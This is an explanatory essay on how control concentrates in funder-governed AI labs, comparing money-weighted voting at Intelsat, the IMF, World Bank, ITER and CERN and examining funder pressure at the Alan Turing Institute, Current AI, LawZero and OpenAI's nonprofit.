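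EuroHPC then postponed the deadline for medium-scale sites to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Those commitments will also determine the states' votes. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reported that on 25 November EuroHPC also moved the deadline for large sites, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* adds that this was to give bidders more time to prepare.

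Bidders have doubts about the funding. Only €1 billion of the €5 billion promised by the EU is available now, and the rest depends on a 2028–2034 EU budget that governments haven't agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Fakti.bg also cites the news site Reporter, which industry experts told that the main concern is demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

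The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. As of early December 2026, the scheme has no gigafactories, so no state has yet cast a money-weighted vote on one.

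## What happened to control in older international bodies that tied votes to money?

Governments have cast votes weighted by money or use in other international bodies for decades, though no state has yet cast a money-weighted vote on a European gigafactory. If funder-weighted voting concentrates control over time, the largest payers in those bodies should have gained more control. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a useful test because one member started with a majority of the votes.

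### Intelsat's first bargain

In 1962 the US Congress passed a law creating COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Six of its 15 directors represented the communications carriers, six represented the general public, and the US president appointed the other three. In 1964 the US, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. A committee of the members governed it and COMSAT managed it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends early Intelsat as a model for an international AI project and describes how its voting worked.

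Votes followed each member's expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The US made more international calls than anyone else. The founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. It began with 60.1% of the votes. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the US share could never fall below 50.5%. (The figures don't quite fit together. Cutting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the true starting share was probably nearer 61%.)

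The US could therefore block any proposal. It could not pass the fourteen most important kinds of decision alone, because those needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the US had to win over at least one European country. But on some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The US could then go ahead if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported it, and the Europeans, with roughly 31% of the votes, could only delay the decision by those two months.

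In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

### Why the US accepted less than it could have taken

The US could have built the satellite system alone. COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and had contracted for the first satellite before the other countries signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they didn't have the technology.

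The US shared control partly because of the Cold War. It wanted developing countries to choose an American-led network over anything the Soviet Union might offer, and imposing a system from Washington would have undercut that effort. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and an international body in which each nation had one vote decided who could use which radio frequencies.

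The US kept the talks small and away from the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to insist on one member, one vote. It got a majority quickly by promising to renegotiate later. The US and Europe both expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position when they renegotiated, so the US negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

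This was a reasonable trade because the US cared most about the early decisions. Otherwise the telephone company AT&T would probably have built the system, and it was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and suited traffic between rich countries. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and work with simpler stations. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing and before the US gave up its majority.

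### The permanent agreement

Talks on permanent rules began in 1969. They stalled until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim rules, from 1964 | Permanent rules, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of votes | US: 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No governor above 40% |
| Major decisions | The US plus 12.5%, or plus 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors but three |
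| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |

The INTELSAT treaty (1971) set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all use of the satellites. Members contributed capital according to that share, and their votes on the Board of Governors were based on nearly the same figure. A member whose use fell would therefore lose votes without anyone having to agree to it.

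Because votes were capped at 40%, the largest user could have a smaller share of the votes than of the capital. A member that accounted for half of all use had to supply half of the capital, but the board shared its ten points of votes above the cap equally among the other governors. On a board of 20, each of the other 19 would get about half a point, which would matter much more to a governor with 1% of the votes than to one with 10%.

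A member with 40% of the votes could still stop the other governors from reaching two-thirds, as in the four-funder lab. The second route to a decision removed that veto, because a motion also passed if all but three governors agreed, however few votes they held. With 20 governors, 17 could overrule the US, so the US now needed three other governors on its side to block a motion.

The permanent agreement also created two bodies with equal votes. One was an Assembly of the member states, which decided on proposals to amend the agreement. The other was a meeting of the "signatories", the governments or telephone companies that put up the money. (Forethought's summary describes voting in this second body as weighted by use, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote.)

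Intelsat lasted another 28 years under these rules. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules didn't allow price discrimination, so competition in rich countries also forced down its prices in poor ones. The end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought attributes the privatisation to these changes and does not blame the vote cap.

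### How the IMF turns money into votes

The IMF and the World Bank both date from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Each IMF member has a quota, which is the amount it must pay in. According to the IMF (2026), the quota also guides how much a member can borrow, and it determines the member's votes together with its basic votes. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights of quota. (The special drawing right is the IMF's own reserve asset and unit of account.)

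Since 2008 a formula has suggested what each member's share of the quotas ought to be:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each item is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of 60% measured at market exchange rates and 40% adjusted for price differences between countries. Openness is the sum of a member's payments and receipts for trade, income and transfers. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent slightly narrows the gaps between members, so one that scores 100 times as high as another gets a share only 79 times as large. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

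The formula is only a guide. The IMF's governors must review quotas at least every five years, but a change needs 85% of the votes. The US has about 16.5%, so it can block a change alone. No other country can, although any group with more than 15% between them can. Rich countries together have far more than that. Lockwood Payton calculated in 2010 that the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, made up about 15% of the IMF's membership but held 64% of the votes on its Board of Governors.

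Smaller countries also lose some control over the votes they have. A large member has its own executive director on the board that runs the IMF from day to day, while small members form groups that each elect one director to cast all the group's votes. The World Bank works in a similar way, and its directors can't split their votes, so a country that disagrees with the rest of its group has its votes counted on the other side.

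The World Bank's main lending arm also weights votes by members' shares of its capital, with a small allowance of basic votes. Forethought's survey lists different thresholds for different decisions: 85% to amend the founding agreement, 80% to add directors and 75% to increase the capital. On its own, the US can block only the first of these. Members raised the amendment threshold from 80% to 85% in 1989, as the US share was slipping below 20%, which preserved the US veto. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes an effective American veto at both the IMF and the World Bank, and American officials have lately been pressing both to drop their work on climate.

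### How basic votes shrank

Basic votes were meant to give small countries a voice in the IMF whatever the size of their quotas. Each member originally had 250, and together these made up about 11% of all votes. Governments then raised quotas repeatedly but left the figure at 250, so by the 2000s basic votes were only about 2% of the total, even though the membership had roughly quadrupled. A reform agreed in 2008 and in effect since 2011 tripled the basic votes and fixed their share at about 5.5%, so quota increases no longer reduce it. Split among 191 members, that is about 0.03% each.

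A lab could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives each of four funders 10 basic votes and distributes another 60 according to money, so that basic votes make up 40% of the total. If later funding rounds triple the money votes to 180, basic votes fall to about 18%, and small funders lose more than half of this protection even though nobody voted to reduce it. Defining basic votes as a fixed percentage of all votes avoids this.

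The World Bank Group has gone further at the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, a smaller arm that insures investors against political risks such as expropriation. The agency adds "parity votes" so that developed and developing countries have equal votes overall.

### Why votes lag behind payments

When the World Bank opened, members' shares roughly matched their financial contributions. According to a passage quoted in Forethought's survey, some large shareholders, especially the US, now have influence out of proportion to what their membership costs them. The IMF has a related problem because some of its money comes from voluntary loans by members, which don't count towards votes, so a country can lend more without gaining any say.

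China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's, yet Japan still has a slightly larger share of IMF votes, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). The article reports that Brazil wants the votes redistributed, and that the countries with the most power don't want to make room for others.

Voting shares sometimes change. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform to give emerging economies more influence, but it couldn't take effect without the US. Congress approved it more than five years later, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* blames the delay largely on a struggle between the US government and Congress. Congress has no seat at the IMF, but it in effect held the American veto and could use it by not acting.

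The next increase has met the same obstacle, although it would not redistribute any votes. In December 2023 the governors agreed to raise all quotas by 50%. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reported that the agreement left out the reallocation that many countries had demanded. The increase takes effect only when members with at least 85% of all quotas have consented in writing (IMF, 2025). The US has about 17.4% of the quotas, slightly more than its share of the votes, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it.

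The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline for consent to quota increases. In May it moved the deadline to 15 November 2026 (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In mid-October the US administration was still seeking Congress's approval and wanted any redistribution of shares to follow a new formula, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026).

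Talks on redistribution have moved even more slowly. The IMF's steering committee of finance ministers had asked for possible approaches by June 2025. *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), by Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the IMF, notes that the deadline then slipped to spring 2026 and the goal shrank to a set of principles. In those principles, which appeared in April 2026, members agreed to work on a new formula and protect the poorest countries' shares, but also to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. That protects members whose share is too large as well as those whose share is too small. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported on 20 October that the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small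 members.

### ITER: weighted votes behind a wall of vetoes

ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has seven members: the EU, the US, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Members' votes are weighted by their contributions. Forethought's survey lists the EU at 45% of the vote and each of the others at 10%, but those figures add up to 105%, so the others must have about 9% each.

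Under a simple majority, the EU would need only one ally to win, and the other six members could beat it only by acting together. On the Banzhaf index of voting power, the EU would have about 84% of the power and each of the others less than 3%.

But the members can use weighted votes only on questions that don't require unanimity. They must agree unanimously on the budget, changes to cost sharing, the election of the director-general, new members, amendments and the rules of procedure. They also had to agree unanimously on the weighted voting system. A member that pays 9% of the costs can therefore block a new budget as easily as the EU can. This protects the smaller funders well, but any one of them can hold up the project when costs rise.

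### CERN: equal votes and very unequal bills

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each of its 25 member states one vote in its governing Council, regardless of how much it contributes. According to CERN's table of contributions for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the members' total, or about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2 million. Germany, the UK, France and Italy together pay 58% and have four votes. The 13 smallest contributors pay about 12.5% and would have a majority if they voted together.

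Associate members have no vote in the Council, even when they pay more than a full member. India, an associate member, contributes 18.9 million francs, about nine times as much as Estonia, a full member.

The Council also approves the scale of contributions, so states with equal votes decide their unequal shares of the costs. Germany has one vote whether its share rises or falls. A large contributor therefore can't gain control through extra votes, though it can still leave.

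The option to stay out can be worth more than votes. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, developing countries had a majority and wanted decisions by simple majority. The US, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community wanted a more inclusive rule. Lockwood Payton writes that the developing countries accepted consensus because the powerful minority refused to negotiate under majority rule, and a treaty without that minority would have been worth little.

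### How common each rule is

Equal votes, as at CERN, are more than twice as common among international organisations as weighted votes, as at ITER. This comparison comes from a dataset by the political scientists Lockwood Payton and Daniel Blake, which covers about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, but how democratic the founding members were made no significant difference.

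An international AI lab might be both small and security-related, which would make unanimity the most likely choice if governments kept to past practice. It would also be expensive, which suggests weighted votes, as in the development banks. The dataset counts rules and doesn't follow members' shares over time, so it can't show whether weighted voting tends to concentrate control. Many organisations also use different rules for different bodies and questions, which the percentages don't fully reflect.

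### Who can reopen the shares

None of these bodies let its largest member steadily gain votes. The US was strongest in Intelsat, the IMF and the World Bank near the beginning. Afterwards, members' shares fell, stayed the same or rose, depending on who could get them reconsidered.

The US had promised to renegotiate the Intelsat agreement and couldn't use its votes to cancel the renegotiation. The permanent agreement that followed tied votes to each member's use of the system, so shares could change without a new negotiation. The IMF also has a compulsory review of shares, but the US can block any resulting change, which leaves every member's share fixed until Congress acts. Emerging economies' shares rose when Congress finally approved the 2010 reform. At ITER, any single member can block a change to how costs are divided.

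The same choice could decide who runs a lab with four funders that hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes. Suppose they have paid $100 million in those proportions, and then pay another $10 million, $40 million, $30 million and $20 million respectively. If votes automatically follow total payments, the shares become 25%, 32.5%, 25% and 17.5%, and the first funder loses its lead to the second. If changing the shares takes two-thirds of the votes, the first funder can block the change and keep 40% of the votes after paying a quarter of the money.

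Governments couldn't simply buy more votes in these treaty bodies. An IMF member can't raise its own quota by offering more money, and under Intelsat's permanent rules a member gained votes by using the satellites more, up to the cap. A company that needs cash, by contrast, can create new voting shares and sell them to whoever will pay.

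## Why does control of a publicly or charitably funded lab tend to concentrate?

Suppose several governments put $60 million into a new lab, a charity puts in $40 million, and each funder's votes are proportional to its contribution. The governments, voting together, have 60% of the votes. The lab then needs bigger computers, and an investor adds $300 million. Of the $400 million total, the investor has contributed 75%, the governments 15% and the charity 10%, and their votes change to match. The investor can now pass motions alone, including those that need two-thirds of the votes, even though the governments haven't withdrawn any money.

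New funding is the most visible way control becomes concentrated. This can also happen when no funder's contribution changes, and a funder with no votes can sometimes get its way by threatening to stop paying.

### New money

The governments need just over a third of the votes to block a two-thirds motion. Getting from 15% back to 34% would cost them about $115 million, nearly twice what they paid in the first place. If the total after the investor's payment is *T*, and a funder that has paid *a* wants a share *p* of the votes, it must add:

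x = (pT − a) / (1 − p)

For the governments, that is (0.34 × 400 − 60) / 0.66, or about 115. The formula divides by 1 − *p* because each dollar the governments pay also enlarges the total, which raises the contribution they need for a share of *p* by *p* dollars.

| What the governments want | Share of the votes | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| A veto over two-thirds motions | 34% | $115 million |
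| A veto over every motion | 50% | $280 million |
| Their original share | 60% | $450 million |

An alliance is cheaper, because the governments and the charity would need only about $55 million more between them to reach 34% if they agreed always to vote together.

Public funders seldom have such sums at short notice, because they usually fix their grants years ahead. For example, the core grant from EPSRC, the Alan Turing Institute's main funder, rises by £1 million a year, from £18 million in 2024–25 to £22 million in 2028–29, according to the Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

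The example assumes that a dollar buys the same number of votes whenever it arrives, as it does if votes follow total contributions. If a company sells shares instead, their price goes up when the company does well. If the investor agreed that the lab was already worth $300 million, three times what its founders had put in, the new $300 million would buy half the shares and leave the governments with 30%. If the lab was worth $900 million, the investor would get a quarter and the governments would keep 45%. The early funders of a successful lab therefore lose control more slowly if it sells shares than if votes follow contributions.

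Current AI, a foundation that makes grants for public-interest AI projects, plans to grow on a similar scale. It started in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies, and Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that it hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. If it met that goal and votes were proportional to funding, the first funders would together hold at most 16% of the votes.

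This mechanism works only where votes depend on financial contributions. Intelsat's founders accepted a smaller US share as new countries joined, but set a minimum for it. A charity can take a large gift without giving the donor any votes.

### Shares with extra votes

When a company has two classes of shares, its founders usually keep the ones with more votes and sell the others to the public. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. In a company with 1,000 shares, a founder with 91 of them has 910 votes, and the holders of the other 909 have 909. If the company also sells shares with no votes, the founder needs an even smaller percentage.

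Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, collected the governing documents of US companies with two or more classes of shares. Over 80% of the companies let the controlling shareholder go below 10% of the equity without losing control, and a sizable fraction allowed less than 5%. When Snap, which owns Snapchat, went public in 2017, its two founders each held about 18% of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the founders could sell down to 1.4% each and still control the company, which Snap's offering documents didn't mention.

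Control takes a much larger stake when a company has only one class of shares. The figures given in an interview on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance are 51% for certain control and around 30% for effective control. Many small shareholders don't vote, so someone with 30% needs support from only a few others to win a vote.

They worry about the controller's incentives. In a company with many small owners, managers who do badly risk a takeover. A majority owner is safe from takeovers but bears most of the cost of any mistake. A controller with a small stake is safe from takeovers and bears little of the cost. Suppose a decision would cost the company $100 million and give its controller a private benefit worth $10 million. A controller with 40% of the equity would bear $40 million of the cost and would oppose the decision, but one with 4% would bear $4 million and gain $6 million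 overall.

Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that dual-class shares are ever efficient, but they accept that people can reasonably disagree about young companies, where a founder's judgment may be worth protecting. They report that later studies confirmed their prediction that the benefits fall and the costs rise as the years pass. (Bebchuk also wrote an expert report for the lawsuit over Facebook's shares described below.)

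The argument doesn't fully apply to a lab with a public mission, because it concerns the losses that controllers with small stakes impose on other investors. A foundation with a small stake and most of the votes has less to gain from chasing profit, which may be why the lab's founders gave it those votes. But it also has less to lose if the managers do badly. Extra votes can keep either a public funder or a founder in control, so their effect depends on who holds them when the lab starts selling shares.

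### Boards that meet five times a year

The people who formally control a lab usually have other jobs. The Alan Turing Institute's trustees meet as a board up to five times a year, and when the institute advertised for a new chair in July 2026, it asked for about 30 days' work a year. In June 2024 the trustees approved a policy that leaves all day-to-day decisions to the chief executive and the executive team. That team also writes most of the reports the trustees rely on to supervise it.

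In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model a chief executive who gets better advice by telling the board more but also invites closer supervision, so a strict board may learn less than a friendly one. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas tested how much information matters, using US rules from the early 2000s that made many companies appoint more outside directors. Performance improved at companies that were easy for outsiders to learn about and got worse at those that were hard to learn about. An AI lab is probably hard to learn about, since judging an unreleased model takes specialists, computing time and access that only the lab can give.

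The German-born sociologist Robert Michels set out a more general version of this idea in *Political Parties* (1911), which described how socialist parties committed to democracy came under the control of their paid officials. He argued that a large organisation needs full-time leaders, who learn how it works, control its communications and become hard to replace, while ordinary members lose interest. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

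Michels's iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for office for decades and regularly replaced each other. They didn't expect many unions to copy it, because it depended on unusual conditions, including strong local branches and members who spent a lot of time together outside work. Michels was also writing about organisations with huge memberships. If a lab has only six funders, they can pay for their own experts, which the members of a political party can't easily do.

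Boards do have other sources of information. The Turing's trustees hear from auditors, and they commissioned an outside review of one research programme in 2024–25. Even so, UKRI, EPSRC's parent agency, later told the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. Staff can also raise concerns without going through managers. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that 93 employees signed a letter at the end of 2024 saying they lacked confidence in the leadership. Jean Innes, the chief executive, did not resign until the following August.

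### Rules that the largest holder can change

In April 2016 Facebook adopted a plan that would have let its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control, cutting the stake he needed from 12.8% of the equity to about 4.3%. The plan needed shareholder approval, and Zuckerberg approved it with his own majority of the votes. Other shareholders couldn't outvote him, so they could only challenge the plan in court. Facebook dropped it in September 2017, while facing their lawsuit.

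An investor with 75% of a lab's votes can amend the charter alone if amendments need only a two-thirds vote. It could then remove the governments' board seats, the charity's veto over selling the lab's models, or the clause that sets out the lab's purpose. If the governments keep 34%, they can block these changes. Their extra $115 million therefore mostly buys protection for rights they already have.

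The largest holder can't always do as it likes. Company law often gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on changes that target that class, and courts can set aside unfair transactions. Funders may also avoid a lab that has rewritten its promises even once.

At the Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, the members gave up power over their own board. Until 2024 the five founding universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) appointed trustees directly. Now each can only nominate candidates, and the board appoints them. The board must have at least as many independent trustees as university ones, and the independent chair has a casting vote, so the independents win if the two groups tie. The universities agreed to this to meet a funding condition set by EPSRC, which was also one of the institute's six members but had much more influence through its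 funding than its vote.

### How a funder controls a lab without votes

*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, is the standard account of this kind of power. Their theory, resource dependence, is that organisations respond to whoever controls what they need to survive. Dependence is greatest when the resource is essential, the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and there are few other sources. Pfeffer and Salancik also thought organisations would try to reduce their dependence, for example by finding other suppliers, merging with a supplier, or offering it a seat on the board.

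Tiziana Casciaro and Mikolaj Piskorski objected in 2005 that resource dependence theory confuses how unequal two organisations are in power with how much they need each other. In their data on US mergers, companies in industries that depended heavily on each other merged more often, while a large imbalance of power made mergers less likely. The distinction matters for labs because a government that has just named a lab as its national institute needs it to succeed, so its threat to withdraw funding is less believable than its share of the budget suggests. The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, since almost any concession can look like the result of dependence.

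The more often a lab has to ask for money, the more often its funder can make demands. A lab on one-year grants renegotiates five times as often as a lab on a five-year grant. In 2023, EPSRC's expert panel recommended a multi-year arrangement for the Turing. Kedar Pandya, the executive responsible for the review, wrote in the research council's response that long-term clarity would give the institute "certainty and freedom". The five-year grant that followed included a review halfway through.

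Funders can also earmark money for a particular purpose. Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods call the result "Trojan multilateralism" in a 2013 article of that name about global health. Governments gave the World Health Organization and the World Bank large sums for projects the governments had picked. The projects carried the name of one of these organisations, but its members had little collective say over them.

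Suppose a lab has four funders with one vote each. Three give $10 million a year with no conditions, and the fourth gives $70 million for research on military robots. The board can vote on how to spend only $30 million of the lab's $100 million. Although the funders have equal votes, the fourth has already decided how the other $70 million is spent and still has a quarter of the votes on the $30 million.

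A lab can accept earmarked money without losing control. The funder may be unwilling to give the money any other way, and the lab may have proposed the project itself. In 2024–25, £13.7 million of the Alan Turing Institute's £49.0 million income came with restrictions on its use. Much of that paid for joint projects, which are a large part of what a national institute is for.

A supplier can have the same kind of power as a funder. Training AI models takes specialised chips, and a lab that rents them all from one cloud company, or has written all its software for one maker's chips, can't switch quickly. Suppose a lab spends $60 million of its $100 million budget with one cloud company, which then raises its prices by 20%. The lab has to find another $12 million, which is 30% of the rest of its budget. The company could also offer a discount in return for early access to the lab's models.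 Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, supplied its computing and been its customer, and together these roles gave it leverage that its share of the votes would not have. A public computing body such as EuroHPC reduces a lab's dependence on cloud companies, but makes it depend on the governments that allocate the machine time.

### The Alan Turing Institute after the minister's letter

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, asking for defence and national security to be at the centre of the institute's work and suggesting a change of leadership to match. According to the BBC, Kyle wrote that the institute should keep the money it needed for its current reforms, but that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision", and that its longer-term funding could be reviewed the next year. Computer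 Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* also quotes Kyle's statement that the institute's other work would need to change to support the new focus.

Kyle had no vote on the institute's board. EPSRC had none either, because Pandya advised the trustees but wasn't one of them. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* quotes Kyle acknowledging that the institute was independent, but arguing that its "current reliance on public funding" meant it had to show value for money.

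EPSRC supplied £20.3 million in 2024–25, or 41% of the institute's income. Most of this was for running costs such as rent and support staff, which few other funders will pay for. Another £14.4 million came through the institute's trading subsidiary, which handles its defence and security partnership with bodies including the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5. So around 70% of the income came through two channels in which the British government was the main partner.

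The institute had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough by its own estimate to cover about seven months of operating costs, and it had just spent £9.2 million more than it received. It was still due £82 million of its £100 million core grant for April 2025 to March 2029.

The institute agreed that August to do more on defence. Employees complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and warned that the institute was at risk of collapse. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported the complaint and a letter from Gurr. Innes resigned at the end of the month, calling it the right time for new leadership, with the institute's transformation nearly finished (Times Higher Education, *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*).

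Kyle moved to another job in the September reshuffle, within about two months of making the demand, but the policy continued. According to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Patrick Vallance, another minister, told Parliament later that month that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to carry out Kyle's vision. The institute then commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had led the Royal Air Force's warfare centre, to advise the board on supporting the government's defence aims. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported that Gurr left in 2026 to chair the competition regulator, the week before UKRI published its review.

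That review found the institute's value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory" and gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then judge. It also recommended board representation for the institute's main stakeholders, which could turn some informal influence into votes. By then George Williamson was about to take over as chief executive. The July advert for a new chair required candidates to have or be willing to obtain security clearance. It described the institute's work as defence, national security, climate and critical infrastructure, omitting health, which had been one of the three main research areas. The academic review that Times Higher Education reported at the end of November found "positive progress" on value for money.

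Kyle's letter doesn't explain all the changes. The annual report places the decisions on the 78 projects that the institute removed from its portfolio in the year to March 2025, before Kyle wrote, although Computer Weekly credits the letter with that transformation. The chief scientist had already said in April that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. EPSRC's panel had wanted a tighter focus since 2023, and it had supported a strategy in which defence was one of three areas.

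UnHerd (2025) blamed the institute itself for having too little impact, and said the complaints came from employees whose projects had been cut. Other critics think government pressure was an older problem. *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a set of slides by someone who worked on the institute's early research programme, lists "side channels from government" that undermined its independence, and also criticises the way the universities set it up.

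The letter can explain the direction of the change. In 2024 the institute had three areas of roughly equal standing, and two years later its main funder wanted a single mission with defence and security at its core. The funder's panel had written in 2023 that a national institute must be independent and impartial, with a board that protects its independence. The new board had formal independence and a five-year grant, but neither stopped a minister from changing the institute's priorities. The change may have been good for the UK. Elected governments have a reasonable claim to direct public research money, and some of the institute's critics had wanted a clearer purpose for years. But anyone reading the institute's constitution would have expected the trustees to set its priorities.

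### Where Current AI, LawZero and Mila put their funders

Current AI divides its backers into tiers. Fortune reported that Google and Salesforce were "core partners" and that smaller contributors, such as the AI companies Hugging Face and Sakana AI, were "supporters". Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) also names the MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations among its funders. The labels rank funders publicly but don't give them votes. The ranking can still matter when Current AI goes back to the same funders for the other $2.1 billion.

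LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit lab working on safer AI designs, took a different approach. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $30 million in gifts. *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025) lists Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. LawZero (2026) announced its first full board in January. The chair, Maria Eitel, founded the Nike Foundation, and another director, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Neither organisation is on Zeff's list of donors.

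The lab also has an unpaid Global Advisory Council. According to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins*, the council includes two former prime ministers, Ardern and Sweden's Stefan Löfven. These former government leaders can advise the lab, but the six-member board makes the decisions.

LawZero describes its nonprofit form as insulation from market and government pressure. The claim about market pressure is well founded, because a nonprofit has no shares and so nobody can buy a majority of it, but the claim about government pressure is doubtful, because the Alan Turing Institute is also a charity without shares. Canada's government has signed a letter of intent to fund LawZero, and The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety* cites a source who put the sum under discussion at more than $100 million. Even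 in Canadian dollars, that would be more than twice what LawZero raised at its launch. If LawZero gets the money, its independence will depend heavily on how long the grant lasts, whether Ottawa earmarks it, and what other funding the lab could rely on.

Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began, is set up more like the Turing. It is a nonprofit partnership built around two universities, the Université de Montréal and McGill. Quebec's government funds it directly, and its federal money comes through the national AI strategy, which is administered by CIFAR, a research charity. An intermediary like CIFAR can keep ministers at a distance from a lab's research. EPSRC was supposed to do the same in Britain, but Kyle wrote directly to the Turing's chair.

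### What spreads control out

A lab with many funders of similar size is harder for any one of them to control. If ten funders each supply 10% of the budget, the lab can cut costs or find a replacement when one leaves, but if one funder supplies 60%, its departure would probably close the lab. When votes are weighted by money, equal contributions also give funders equal voting power.

The funders have to be separate in practice as well as on paper. Two ministries that answer to the same cabinet, or five charities that take advice from the same adviser, can withdraw together. The Turing's accounts list research councils, strategic partners and trading income as different sources, although most of the money ultimately came from one government.

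The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, charities and universities, has rules against two of the problems described above. Its main corporate funding is general support that companies can't earmark, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Its bylaws also require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to an older Partnership on AI page. A company therefore can't buy a particular project or gain more seats for companies by giving more. But the partnership publishes research and guidance, which costs far less than training models, and a lab that needed hundreds of millions of dollars would find it harder to refuse conditions.

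Spreading power among funders can also leave a lab's managers in control. A funder that supplies 5% of the money and does its own checking on the lab does all the work for a small part of the benefit, so it may leave the job to the others. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, 1932) described the same problem in large American companies, which had so many shareholders that managers with hardly any shares ran the business as they saw fit. Ten equal funders can avoid this by jointly paying for a monitor who has access to the lab's staff and models and must report to all of them.

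## Does OpenAI's nonprofit still control the company?

OpenAI registered in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders, so only its directors could vote and no funder could buy votes. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Tax filings for 2016 list three directors: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and an employee, Chris Clark. By 2019 the board had eight members, and Musk had left it after a feud with Altman over OpenAI's direction. By November 2023 it had six.

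The directors had a legal duty to the public. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, the host reads out a 2020 certificate of incorporation that requires all of the nonprofit's property to go towards ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and forbids using any of it to enrich a private person.
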